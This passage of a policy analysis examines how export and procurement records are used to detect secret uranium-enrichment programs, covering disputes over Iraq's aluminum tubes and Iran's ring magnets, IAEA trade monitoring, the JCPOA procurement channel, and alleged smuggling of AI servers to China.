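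For detection, what states actually buy matters more, and here the record supports Albright and colleagues. A program that imports steel merely for convenience leaves the same order in a supplier's files as one that has no alternative. Khaki's customer may have been able to use lower-quality Iranian steel, but the request for 20 tons of Grade 350 was just as revealing. Kemp disagrees about detection too. He considers a secret centrifuge program enormously difficult to detect, and a government that expects others to watch its purchases can choose a design that avoids the watched goods. Albright and colleagues reply that states are unlikely to accept the extra machines this requires, but a government that feared discovery more than expense might accept them.

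The historical record cannot fully settle the matter, because it includes only programs that someone discovered or a government disclosed. Foreign purchases are one of the main ways secret programs are discovered, so programs that imported heavily are more likely to appear in any survey. A state that had secretly built a small plant with its own steel and workshops would be missing from both Kemp's twenty countries and the reply to them.

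## Two disputed orders: Iraq's aluminum tubes and Iran's ring magnets

In 2001 American intelligence agencies had samples of aluminum tubes that Iraq had ordered abroad. They knew the alloy, dimensions and quantity, but disagreed about the purpose. The CIA believed Iraq would make centrifuge rotors from the tubes. Centrifuge experts at the U.S. Department of Energy thought artillery rockets were more likely, and inspectors later found strong evidence that these experts were right. A similar dispute began in 2013 over an Iranian company's inquiry for ring magnets, which were well below the strength at which export controls apply. In both cases the specification could fit a centrifuge or something else.

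### Iraq orders 60,000 tubes

In 2000, Iraq's military procurement organization set out to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6 aluminum, a strong, heat-treated alloy, according to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright 2003). The tubes were to be 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. A trader in Baghdad passed the order to a company in Jordan. An Australian dealer, who says he found the request on an aluminum industry website, arranged for a mill in southern China to make the tubes for about $15 each.

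Australian intelligence helped uncover the order, and an official asked the dealer for a sample. In May 2001 the mill shipped the first container of about 2,000 tubes. The United States objected, the Chinese government asked the mill to stop production, and Jordan seized the container when it arrived.

The Jordanian company had told the dealer that a firm in Canada would machine the tubes into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a letter from the Canadian firm confirmed this. Albright later telephoned the man who had signed the letter and found that he owned the Jordanian company. A false statement of end use is normally a reason for suspicion, but this one did not help identify the real use. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes without UN approval and monitoring, so its buyers had a reason to lie even if they wanted the tubes only for rockets.

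### Two readings of the same tubes

The CIA had some reason to suspect that the tubes were for centrifuges. Their diameter and wall thickness were within the ranges that the NRC lists for rotor tubes, and Iran uses the same alloy for the rotors of its IR-1. CIA analysts also thought the metal was much stronger than a rocket needed. They took the size of the order as a sign of mass production, because a plant using centrifuges this inefficient would need about 25,000 of them to make enough uranium for two weapons a year.

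The agency later put more weight on tolerances, the amounts by which finished dimensions may differ from those specified. Iraq asked for tighter tolerances in the orders it placed after the seizure. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that these were far tighter than the United States required for comparable rockets, and asked why Iraq would go to such trouble over something that would soon blow up.

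The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), an intelligence note that was secret at the time, presents the opposing case. The department's analysts accepted that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors but considered rockets a more plausible use. An Iraqi factory that IAEA inspectors visited in 1996 had 66,437 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, and the inspectors determined that the factory was making 81-millimeter rockets. Iraq had bought 160,000 such tubes in the 1980s to copy an Italian rocket called the Medusa.

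The table below uses dimensions from Albright. The Zippe rotor belongs to a family of early centrifuges named after Gernot Zippe, one of their main developers. The Hydra 70 is an American rocket.

| Item | Length, mm | Outer diameter, mm | Wall, mm | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought, 2000–2002 | 900 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Tubes Iraq bought for rockets in the 1980s | 900, cut to 868 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
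| Medusa rocket | 868 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Hydra 70 rocket | 916 | 70 | 1.8 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Zippe rotor, 3-inch version | under 400 | 76 | 1 | Aluminum |
| Iraq's carbon-fiber rotor, before 1991 | 614 | about 148 | 1 | Carbon fiber |

The new tubes were identical to the ones Iraq had already bought for rockets. To make something like a Zippe rotor, Iraq would have had to cut each tube to less than half its length and thin the wall to about 1 millimeter, removing roughly 70 percent of the metal. This also weakens the argument that the tubes' tight tolerances pointed to centrifuges, since a buyer who plans to machine away most of the wall has little reason to pay for a precise wall.

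The CIA also compared the tubes with the Beams centrifuge, an American design from the 1940s with a thicker wall. Iraq had experimented with this type in the late 1980s but abandoned it in 1989 without putting uranium gas into a machine. By 1991 it had tested better designs with help from German engineers. According to Albright, Iraq would have needed five times as many aluminum machines to produce the same amount of weapon-grade uranium, and Energy Department experts doubted it would go back to such a crude design.

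CIA analysts replied that the old aluminum machines were the only ones Iraq had built without extensive foreign help, so it might build them again even though better designs existed. The argument was reasonable in 2002, when nobody outside Iraq knew how much of the German knowledge had survived. After the invasion, Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of Iraq's centrifuge program, revealed that he had hidden about 200 design drawings and several key components. He said he would have used these proven designs if anyone had ordered him to start again.

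Two further details suggested that the tubes were for rockets. First, the Department of Energy had reports that the Iraqis were pressure-testing them. This is a typical check for a rocket's motor case, which has to withstand the pressure of burning fuel. A centrifuge builder would normally spin a rotor to check its balance and make sure it can withstand the stress. Second, Iraq wanted the tubes anodized, which means giving the aluminum a protective oxide coating. A centrifuge does not need the coating, because bare aluminum already resists uranium hexafluoride. Rockets benefit from it because they may spend years in storage, and corrosion can ruin them. Many of the tubes from the 1980s had corroded after Iraq left them outdoors without a coating.

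### When a match is not proof

The CIA treated the tubes' resemblance to certain centrifuge rotors as proof that they were meant for centrifuges. That resemblance could settle the question only if the tubes resembled everything else less closely. Because they matched the rocket perfectly, even a perfect match with a centrifuge would have left their purpose open.

The CIA could have discovered this without new intelligence. One of its officers suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, but the agency turned down the request in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It became more confident when the U.S. Army's experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, but the Army's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket at the time.

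Albright describes a January 2003 briefing in which the CIA showed the IAEA a table comparing the tubes with the Beams centrifuge and an older Zippe machine. The table left out the rocket. When someone asked which Zippe machine it showed, the CIA analyst conceded that there had been several and he had chosen the one that fitted. Critics said he had designed a centrifuge around the tubes. Albright took part in this dispute and relied partly on unnamed officials, but later investigations supported his main conclusion about the tubes.

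Physical tests did not resolve the disagreement either. A CIA contractor spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions per minute, a wall speed of about 250 meters per second. The agency believed that later tests showed the tubes could survive 90,000 revolutions per minute, or about 380 meters per second, but the Energy Department disputed the results. All the agencies already agreed that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes, but they disagreed about whether it intended to, which faster tests could not determine.

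### What investigators found in Iraq

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and could investigate the buyer's side of the purchase. They obtained rocket designs, procurement records and minutes of committee meetings, partly through unannounced inspections. They also interviewed the man who had set the tolerances. He explained that a rocket had stuck in its launch tube and blown up during a test, and that he also wanted more accurate rockets. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. A team of centrifuge specialists from four countries added that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges.

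The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the invasion, also judged in 2004 that rockets best explained Iraq's interest in the tubes. It found no program to design a centrifuge with an 81-millimeter rotor.

The group also found evidence that was harder to explain. Iraqi drawings from the 1990s allowed the outer diameter to vary by 0.2 millimeters in either direction. A committee formed in 2000 allowed it to be up to 0.1 millimeters too small, but no larger than specified. Yet shortly before the war, Iraq accepted less precise tubes from its own workshops and used them successfully in flight tests, so the rockets did not need the stricter limits. Iraqis gave the investigators several reasons for these limits. Some engineers had tightened specifications to look effective, without properly analyzing why the rockets missed. Another feared that he would have to pay for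 rejected tubes. Some of the numbers in the order came from engineers who were trying to protect themselves, although Powell had assumed in his question that the buyer had a good technical reason for every one.

### The test of the missing parts

At first, both sides thought the size of the order supported their case. CIA analysts inferred that Iraq was planning a huge plant, while their critics thought a bomb program could not use that many tubes. Each tube was long enough for two rotors, so 60,000 tubes would have made about 120,000 rotors, nearly five times as many as the CIA thought Iraq needed for two bombs a year. The quantity was large but understandable for rockets. Iraq was producing about 10,000 rockets a year, so the order would have lasted six years, and it had only about 7,000 good tubes left at the end of 2002.

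The critics also asked where the other parts were, since no intelligence agency had detected orders for centrifuge parts on anything like the scale required. As Albright points out, besides rotor tubes, 25,000 centrifuges would have needed 50,000 bearings, 25,000 outer casings and 50,000 end caps, many of them made from materials that Iraq could not legally import. Some experts also expected uranium gas to leak from the top of such a narrow rotor, which could have increased the number of machines needed. A calculation by E. von Halle, a retired American enrichment specialist, implies that losing just 0.1 percent of the gas would have raised that number from 25,000 to about 43,000.

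Any real program needs a whole set of components in fixed proportions, so an analyst who suspects that an order is for 25,000 rotors should look for orders of similar numbers of bearings and casings. Finding them greatly strengthens the case, as the variety of goods on Khaki's list did. Not finding them makes the suspected use less likely, but how much less depends on how likely the analyst was to detect such orders if they existed.

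Suppose a program places four other kinds of order and an agency has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each one. The agency would miss all four only about 6 percent of the time, so seeing none of them would be good evidence that the program does not exist. If the chance of noticing each order is 10 percent, the agency would miss all four about 66 percent of the time, and seeing none of them would be weak evidence.

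In Iraq's case, the critics had some reason to expect to see other orders. The buyers of the tubes had faxed exact dimensions and posted requests on public websites, and they would probably have been just as careless when buying bearings. But a government might guard its most incriminating purchases more closely than the rest. Obeidi made a similar point when he denied that the tubes were for centrifuges, saying he would have arranged much better security for such a purchase.

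The test also requires judgment about which goods belong in the set. American agencies did see signs that Iraq was trying to buy magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools, all of which a centrifuge program could use. These signs helped persuade even the Department of Energy that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons program, though the department still thought the tubes were for rockets. After the war, investigators found no such program. Many factories use balancing machines and machine tools, and Iraq said it wanted to produce its own magnets for missiles and field telephones. A few general-purpose machines are much weaker evidence of a centrifuge program than thousands of bearings in the right proportion to the rotors.

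North Korea shows how the test can mislead in the other direction. In 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge plant that could be fully operational by mid-decade. According to Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, the most important evidence was that North Korea had sought thousands of aluminum tubes from Germany and Russia. The tubes matched the outer casing of a P2-type centrifuge, but they were easy to buy and not a reliable sign of a plant on their own. Albright saw no evidence of large purchases of more sensitive parts and concluded that a large plant probably did not exist. He suggested that North Korea might have stored the tubes, bought them for someone else, or given up its plans to expand.

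In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American experts an enrichment plant. It may have built the plant after 2007, so the plant's existence does not prove the CIA right about the schedule. But North Korea had evidently obtained the other parts, and it is known to have sought some of them abroad. A state can also make parts at home, use old stock or buy components in stages, so the test is better at confirming a suspicion than at ruling one out.

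### Iran's inquiry for 100,000 magnets

In February 2013 Albright took the other side of a similar argument. His research group, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), published a message in which an Iranian trading company asked on a Chinese website for 100,000 ring magnets, which steady the tops of centrifuge rotors. ISIS dated the inquiry to late 2011 and took it as a sign that Iran intended to greatly expand its enrichment program. The order would have been enough for up to 50,000 centrifuges, more than five times as many as Iran had, according to Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013). It was unclear whether the company obtained the magnets.

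After consulting a centrifuge expert and an unnamed European government, Albright concluded that the magnets generally matched those in the IR-1 and would require only minor changes to the bearing. He left out the dimensions because he considered them too sensitive to publish, so outside experts could not check his conclusion. The published message still included the magnets' strength, 3 megagauss-oersteds (MGOe).

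This unit measures a magnet's maximum energy product, which indicates how much magnetic energy a given volume of the material can provide. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list covers magnets starting at 10 MGOe. Because the Iranian company had asked for magnets less than a third as strong, some commentators doubted that they could be for centrifuges.

Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis (2013), in *Ring Magnets*, tested this objection against an earlier purchase. In 1991 Pakistan had tried to buy ring magnets for its P2 centrifuges from a German company. The nuclear journalist Mark Hibbs, who later reported the grade requested, confirmed to them that it was 18 kilojoules per cubic meter, which they give as 2.4 MGOe. (A direct conversion gives about 2.3, but this does not affect their argument.) Pakistan had therefore wanted weaker magnets than Iran did, for a more advanced machine than the IR-1.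 Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis concluded that the Iranian magnets were strong enough for a first-generation centrifuge.

Their comparison counters the claim that magnets of 3 MGOe are too weak, but it does little to show what these magnets were for. Pakistan wanted magnets made of alnico, an alloy of aluminum, nickel and cobalt, while the Iranian company asked for ferrite, a cheap ceramic. Alnico usually produces a stronger field and loses its magnetism more easily, so two magnets with the same energy product can behave differently in a bearing. An energy product of 3 MGOe is also ordinary for ferrite, so a loudspeaker magnet could match just as well.

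The dimensions would have been more informative. Pakistan's magnets measured 52.8 by 36.8 by 8 millimeters, with tolerances of a few hundredths of a millimeter. Those in the older P1, the model for the IR-1, are similar in size. If the inquiry had specified nearly the same dimensions, it would have been harder to explain as an ordinary industrial purchase. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis accept that the magnets may have been for another purpose and say the dimensions would help clarify this.

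### The skeptics' case

Common Dreams (2013) collected the objections of Yousaf Butt, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Butt pointed out that manufacturers use such magnets in loudspeakers, electric motors and medical scanners, and criticized ISIS for not discussing these uses. He also questioned why a buyer would accept dimensions that ISIS described as "almost exactly" right. Ceramic magnets are brittle and very hard to machine, so customers normally order the exact size they need. One possible answer, from Albright's assessment, is that Iran could adjust the bearing instead of the magnet. This is feasible in principle, but it is hard to see why someone ordering 100,000 magnets would not ask for the right size.

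Butt also thought a secretive nuclear program would be unlikely to advertise such a large order on a public website. The apparent supplier was a tiny firm in Chennai, India, whose owner said his magnets went into loudspeakers, coils and medical equipment. The openness of the tube orders was a good argument against the CIA's theory about Iraq, but a similar argument is less convincing here. Iraq was buying an alloy it could not legally import, whereas a buyer of ordinary ferrite magnets might expect to attract less attention by acting like any other customer.

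The customer's identity gave more reason for suspicion. Canada had sanctioned the Iranian trading company in 2012 for supporting "proliferation sensitive" activities. But Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis note that Canada did not say publicly what the company had done. A trading company can also have several customers, so the sanctions alone do not show who wanted the magnets.

Another reason for doubt is that the public case rested on the magnets. Fifty thousand IR-1s would also need 50,000 sets of rotor tubes and bellows, along with casings and motors. Iranian buyers had sought some of the other materials, such as the steel in Khaki's case. Iran did not later install nearly that many IR-1s at its declared sites, but the purchase may have failed, or Iran may have changed its plans, especially after the 2015 nuclear agreement limited its enrichment. The purchase inquiry was worth investigating, but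 the published evidence did not establish that Iran was planning 50,000 centrifuges.

### Orders below a control threshold

Commentators who dismissed the inquiry because 3 is below the listed threshold of 10 mistook that threshold for the minimum a centrifuge needs. This was a different mistake from the CIA's. The threshold determines when an exporter needs a license, but a weaker magnet may still work in a centrifuge.

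The gap exists because a control list is a compromise. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis explain that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group negotiate thresholds to restrict dangerous trade without disrupting ordinary commerce. Balancing these aims is especially difficult for the IR-1, because its technology is more than thirty years old and does not require the best modern materials. A threshold low enough to cover Pakistan's magnets would also have covered many ordinary ferrite magnets, so companies would have needed export licenses for loudspeaker parts.

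Buyers can take advantage of this gap, as Iran and Pakistan have tried with other goods. A buyer may accept weaker goods to avoid applying for a license, or because the machine needs nothing better. An order just below a threshold can suggest that the buyer knows the rules, but 3 MGOe is too far below 10 to be much evidence of the buyer's intentions.

Catch-all controls can cover an order for unlisted magnets, but only if somebody has a reason to suspect the buyer. The seller ordinarily doesn't have to apply for a license, so officials may never see a record of the sale. Officials also have many more innocent orders to sort through, so each order is weaker evidence. To decide which orders to examine more closely, an analyst needs to know the minimum requirements of an old but workable centrifuge and which other parts its builder would have to buy.

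## How nuclear inspectors have used trade information

Governments and outside analysts argued over what Iraq's tubes and Iran's magnets were for. IAEA inspectors have the broader job of checking whether a state has told them about all its nuclear activities. For decades they made little use of information about purchases and mainly accounted for uranium and plutonium at declared sites, so a state could pass its inspections while building a secret plant elsewhere. Iraq's hidden program, discovered in 1991, persuaded governments to let the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear activities.

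Trade records are useful to inspectors because the foreign seller keeps them, so the inspected state cannot easily alter them. But the seller usually has no obligation to the inspectors. *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls* (Dorawa and Wallace, 2023) points out that export-control law binds the exporting company and punishes violations with fines, whereas the legal burden of applying safeguards to a new reactor falls on its buyer. A German maker of vacuum pumps has to satisfy German licensing officials, but the IAEA learns about the company's customers only if someone chooses, or has agreed, to pass the information on.

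### Trade that states must report

The Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt on top of its basic safeguards agreement, made some of this reporting compulsory. Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues describe its two lists in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions*. The first contains 15 nuclear-related activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, that a state must declare if they take place on its territory. The second contains equipment and materials whose export it must report. For each export, the state identifies the item and reports the quantity, date and place where the buyer intends to use it. An importing state has to provide information only when the IAEA asks it to confirm a particular delivery.

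Suppose one country reports shipping 500 rotor tubes to an address in another. Inspectors can check whether the second country has declared any centrifuge work at that address. If it has not, they can ask it to confirm the delivery and explain what the tubes are for.

The export list largely matches the 1995 trigger list and leaves out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary applications. A state would therefore report finished rotor tubes but not the maraging steel bars that a workshop could make them from. If an American company had legally exported the 20 tons of steel that Khaki wanted, the sale would not have appeared in a Protocol declaration.

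Janssens and colleagues also find it surprising that the Protocol focuses on exports, because the IAEA evaluates one country at a time and that country's imports would seem to matter most. They recommend more systematic import declarations for the listed equipment, but consider it unrealistic to expect states to report every dual-use import.

The system also depends on what the exporting government knows and is willing to reveal. Tarvainen (2009) notes in *Unfair Trade* that governments may be unaware of trade in free-trade zones, where controls are often minimal, and that a government taking part in secret nuclear trade will not declare it. A state can also stop cooperating. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021 and later removed monitoring equipment. These steps caused the IAEA to lose track of the country's centrifuges, rotors and bellows, according to Frazier (2024) in *Eighteenth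 six-month report of the Facilitator*.

### Inquiries and refusals that states may report

The IAEA learned from Libya's program how much it had been missing. Before December 2003, the agency had picked up weak signs of undeclared activity there but did not know whether they were important, recalls Tarvainen, who later headed its procurement unit. The agency set up that unit in November 2004 to bring together everything it knew about procurement networks, including details that might become meaningful only years later.

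In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments for trade information that the Protocol does not require. By the end of 2007 it had approached about 20 states, and several were reporting export denials, in which a government had refused a license, and suspicious inquiries that companies had received but not fulfilled. The IAEA promised to keep the information confidential.

Refused orders are useful to inspectors because they do not appear in records of completed trade. A refusal shows what a buyer lacked at a certain time, and the buyer may try again in another country. By 2009, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had a system for sharing notices of denials, so that one member would not license a sale another had refused, but the IAEA did not receive these notices regularly.

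*Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014) describes three main sources of trade information. Several governments passed on the complete original inquiries, trade databases showed the flow of goods between countries, and business directories helped analysts work out what a state's own factories could make. Analysts compare this information with what the state has declared. If a state declares no enrichment work but its trading companies keep asking foreign firms for vacuum pumps, frequency converters and high-strength steel, analysts have a reason to investigate.

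Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes the routine work of checking whether quantities, dates, addresses and company names agree across declarations and trade records. The IAEA regularly monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts, but checks trade in carbon fiber, lasers and mass spectrometers only case by case. When analysts find signs of an undeclared transfer, the agency can question the state or send inspectors, within the limits of the safeguards agreement.

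How much a purchase reveals also depends on what the country already makes. Janssens and colleagues argue that if a country has no known centrifuge industry, even an attempt to buy an item with purely nuclear uses could justify a request for clarification or a special inspection. If a country already makes centrifuges for a declared plant, as Iran does, extra production for a secret one is much harder to discover. Analysts can then estimate how much the country's known machines could produce and watch for orders of additional specialized equipment.

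It is hard to judge how well trade analysis has worked, because neither Tarvainen nor Mead describes a case in which a company's report led inspectors to a secret site. The promise of confidentiality may explain this, since publishing a success could expose the government or company that helped. There is stronger public evidence that trade data helps inspectors in a more modest way, by giving them better questions to ask.

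The IAEA's staff tried to make the voluntary reporting more systematic. They proposed that the agency's Board of Governors ask all member states, rather than just a few, for information on certain exports, inquiries and denials, along with relevant information from suppliers. States could still have declined. The proposal went to Committee 25, a temporary committee on strengthening safeguards, which failed to agree on any specific recommendations.

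Tarvainen does not explain why the proposal failed. Janssens and colleagues mention that some people fear industrial espionage when companies' trade data goes to an international agency. Governments may also have worried that a notice of refusal would reveal what their intelligence services knew about the buyer, and importing countries had little reason to welcome more reports about themselves. These objections are plausible, but they are not documented as reasons for any government's vote. Because the committee adopted nothing, the failure of this proposal does not show that governments disliked it in particular.

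### Why companies hesitate to report

A government can pass on an inquiry only if the company that received it reports it. Project Alpha began at King's College London in 2011, with British government funding, to study how companies handle such inquiries and help them do it better. Over two years, its team worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies in Britain and abroad. Daniel Salisbury, one of the researchers, described what the team had learned in *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* (2013), published by the Arms Control Association.

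Companies were often keen to help if they could do so cheaply and in confidence. But many were likely to hesitate because they feared prosecution, even when they had turned the customer down. Reporting one suspicious inquiry may prompt officials to ask about a company's earlier sales to similar customers. Reports can also contain commercial secrets, such as who wants to buy a product.

Salisbury therefore recommended that companies report anonymously through a neutral third party, which could remove identifying details before sharing the information with governments and other firms. Project Alpha was such a third party, so its team had an interest in this conclusion. The reasoning is still sound, because companies have less to fear from a body that cannot prosecute. But an inspector may need some of the removed details, such as which other goods the same customer bought from the company.

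Cost also matters because the makers of the most sensitive parts are often small firms with little money or staff for background checks. In a 2009 British government survey of more than 500 exporters, 82 percent said compliance cost them 1 to 10 percent of revenue, and 12 percent said it cost more. Large aerospace and defense companies usually have better systems, but buyers of centrifuge parts are less likely to approach them. Salisbury suggested that these large companies require their suppliers to adopt proper checks as a condition of doing business. Project Alpha also asked firms to become "Partners Against Proliferation", which meant following good practice, encouraging their business partners to do the same, and reporting suspicious inquiries to the team.

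A company can follow the law without bringing suspicious orders to light. Every nuclear-related case that a UN panel on Iran sanctions investigated for its 2013 report involved at least some goods outside the UN's control lists. Officials may learn of such orders only if a company's sales staff recognize the problem and decide to report it. Buyers also evade lists of banned customers by changing their names. An American indictment of one supplier to Iran's missile program listed 13 company names and eight personal aliases.

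### Why customs statistics reveal less than expected

Customs statistics seem to offer a way around this reluctance, since companies must declare their shipments and many countries publish the totals. Traders classify goods under the Harmonized System, a set of product codes that customs services use around the world. An analyst can look up a code in the UN's Comtrade database and see how much of that category one country sold to another.

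However, the categories do not match export-control lists. Code 8401.20 covers machinery for separating isotopes and its parts, but a smuggler has good reason to use a different code. Many of the other goods a centrifuge plant needs belong to broad categories. The frequency converters that drive centrifuge motors come under 8504.40, "static converters", which also includes phone chargers. A country that imports millions of chargers could buy a thousand frequency converters without visibly changing the total.

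The same problem arises with AI hardware. Code 8471.50, for computer processing units, covers many AI servers but also ordinary web servers and desktop computers sold without a screen or keyboard, so it does not show whether a server contains AI chips.

Prices can help separate such goods. Janssens and colleagues describe tools that search trade data for unusual prices, quantities or combinations of products. These tools work best when there is little ordinary trade. Suppose a country imports 100,000 ordinary servers a year at $5,000 each. If it also imports 100 AI servers with eight H100s each, at $250,000 a server, the average price rises by only about 5 percent, which could easily be a normal change in the market. If the country usually imports only 1,000 ordinary servers a year, the same purchase raises the average to about $27,000.

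Even a clear anomaly would not identify the buyer, because public statistics generally give totals for countries rather than companies. Some commercial databases contain more detailed customs records, but Janssens and colleagues note that certain countries and regions release no data. Goods shipped through a trading hub may also appear as exports to the hub. An analyst can use customs data to decide where to look, but needs an invoice, a company's report or an inspection to find out what arrived.

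### How Iran applied to buy nuclear goods

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), required foreign governments to obtain the UN Security Council's approval before most sales of listed goods to Iran. Inspectors therefore did not have to reconstruct Iran's purchases afterward from scattered records. This system, known as the procurement channel, is the closest precedent for an agreement that licenses an inspected state's purchases. Its purpose was to keep Iran from stockpiling listed goods or diverting them to a secret program, according to King's College London's *The Iranian nuclear procurement channel* (2016).

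The channel covered both of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, so it included the dual-use goods that the Additional Protocol leaves out. Governments also had to seek approval for any unlisted goods they judged could contribute to activities inconsistent with the deal. *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, sets out the procedure. A hypothetical sale of a listed machine tool from a German company to an Iranian car factory can illustrate it.

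The company first applied to the German government, since private firms could not approach the Security Council themselves. Germany then sent the Council a proposal that described the machine, named the exporter and importer, and stated what the factory would use it for and at what address. Iran's Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade had to certify this information for a car factory, and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran did so for nuclear uses.

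The Security Council passed the proposal to the Procurement Working Group, whose participants were China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief. The group had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension, and could approve the sale only by consensus. If it recommended refusal, any two members could refer the case within five working days to the Joint Commission, the body that oversaw the deal, which had ten more working days to decide. The Council then had five working days to approve or reject the sale.

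An application that went through every stage could take up to ten weeks. The average application took 50 calendar days (Byrne Nason 2021, *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator*). If the Council approved the sale, it issued a letter that the company could send with the machine and show to customs officials.

Germany also needed the right to verify that the factory was using the machine for the stated purpose at the stated address. The supplier's government, not the IAEA, was responsible for this check. The working group shared proposals for nuclear uses with the IAEA, and IAEA representatives attended some of the group's meetings as observers. They attended one of seven between December 2017 and June 2018, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2018). Byrne Nason's report gives the number of proposals and approvals but not the number of end-use visits, so it does not show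 how often governments used their right to check.

Some projects that the deal encouraged did not need approval. These included redesigning Iran's Arak reactor, converting part of the Fordow enrichment site to produce stable isotopes, and exchanging enriched uranium for natural uranium. Suppliers' governments had to notify the Security Council and the Joint Commission ten days in advance. For most equipment for light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor, they only had to give notice within ten days of delivery. Governments still needed the right to verify how Iran used the goods.

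The channel made trade data easier to interpret because investigators could first check whether the Security Council had approved a shipment. If aluminum alloy was on its way to Iran without the required approval, the sale broke the rules, and investigators did not have to argue about whether the alloy was for rockets, aircraft or centrifuges. An Iranian authority had also signed a statement of the intended use of each approved item, so an inspector who later found the item somewhere else could challenge that statement.

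### Few applications, and some sales without them

By June 2018, nearly two and a half years after it opened, the channel had received 37 requests, most of them from Germany. Elana DeLozier and Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote that year that most of the goods appeared to be for ordinary users such as carmakers, drug companies and the oil industry. Only one or two requests were for Iran's declared nuclear program. Britain blocked one proposal for Kazakhstan to sell Iran 950 tons of uranium concentrate over three years.

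DeLozier and Henderson found the low total suspicious because routine maintenance of nuclear sites alone should have required more imports. They acknowledged that the deal had shrunk the program and exempted some projects. Iran could also have bought goods just below the control thresholds, which would have been legal in many cases. By itself, a small number of applications can mean either that Iran was buying little or that sellers were not applying.

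Other evidence showed that at least some sellers were not applying for approval. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments on their way to Iran between May 2016 and December 2017. All contained goods that should have gone through the channel, including tungsten cylinders, which weapons designers can use in place of uranium when they test a design. A week later the United States reported that carbon fiber and aluminum alloy had also gone to Iran without approval. The UN's public report did not identify the supplying countries.

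DeLozier and Henderson saw a loophole in the rule that the supplier, not Iran, had to seek approval. If someone found goods that an Iranian buyer had accepted, the buyer could claim to have assumed that the seller had permission. It was easier to prove that the seller had broken the rules than that Iran had.

The Emirates reported the first seizure almost two years after it happened. DeLozier and Henderson inferred that Emirati officials had been watching the supply route in the meantime, since intelligence services would often rather watch a network than alert it. If they were right, the governments with the best information had a reason to withhold it from the body that was supposed to check Iran's purchases.

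### The end of the channel

The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and gave up its place in the working group. It could no longer block an application there, and only a new Security Council resolution could undo an approval, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel*. The United States also restored its own sanctions, which could penalize companies for trade that the UN had approved.

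Sellers applied less often over time, making 37 requests in the first two and a half years and only 15 in the next three. The total had reached 44 by December 2019, with none in the preceding six months, according to Pecsteen de Buytswerve (2019), in *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator*. By June 2021 the total was 52, from only five countries. The Security Council had approved 37 of these and rejected five, and the applicants had withdrawn the other ten.

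American sanctions probably explain much of this decline, because they led many Western companies to reduce or end their business with Iran. The working group kept meeting. By May 2025 it had met 99 times, but it had no proposals to review in the preceding six months, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

On September 28, 2025, the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran returned through the "snapback" procedure, which let a party to the deal restore them if it believed Iran was breaking its commitments. Debevoise's *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025) describes comprehensive restrictions on finance and trade, though the law firm expected little effect on Western companies that had already left Iran.

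Iran, Russia and China held that the resolution behind the deal expired on October 18, 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran, Russia, China question IAEA's mandate after end of UN resolution* (2025). That resolution was also the legal basis for the procurement channel, so the channel appears to have ended by late October whichever side was right. The two sides still disagreed about whether UN sanctions had replaced it.

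## AI servers diverted to China

A server with advanced AI chips needs an American license to go to China, so investigators have a simple test, as with the procurement channel for Iran. But finding out where the servers went is hard. In the main criminal cases, the buyer on paper was a company elsewhere in Asia, and the seller had to judge whether that company would keep the servers.

Sellers can vet the buyer, ask for a signed end-user certificate, visit the place where the servers are supposed to be, and compare serial numbers with their own records. Court documents give some idea of how well these checks work, but most of the evidence is still allegations. Prosecutors have charged about 15 people in the three main cases, and only one is known to have pleaded guilty.

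### An order for Thailand that fell through

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that two Americans and a man from Hong Kong began planning in May 2023 to buy AI servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. That October, one of the Americans allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California, including 600 with chips that needed a license for export to China. He signed a certification that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

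An email about an upcoming compliance review made the seller suspicious that month. In it, the American asked the seller to include his two partners in the correspondence. The seller replied that one partner's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. In February the chipmaker tried to confirm the end user in Thailand but could not, and the sale did not go ahead.

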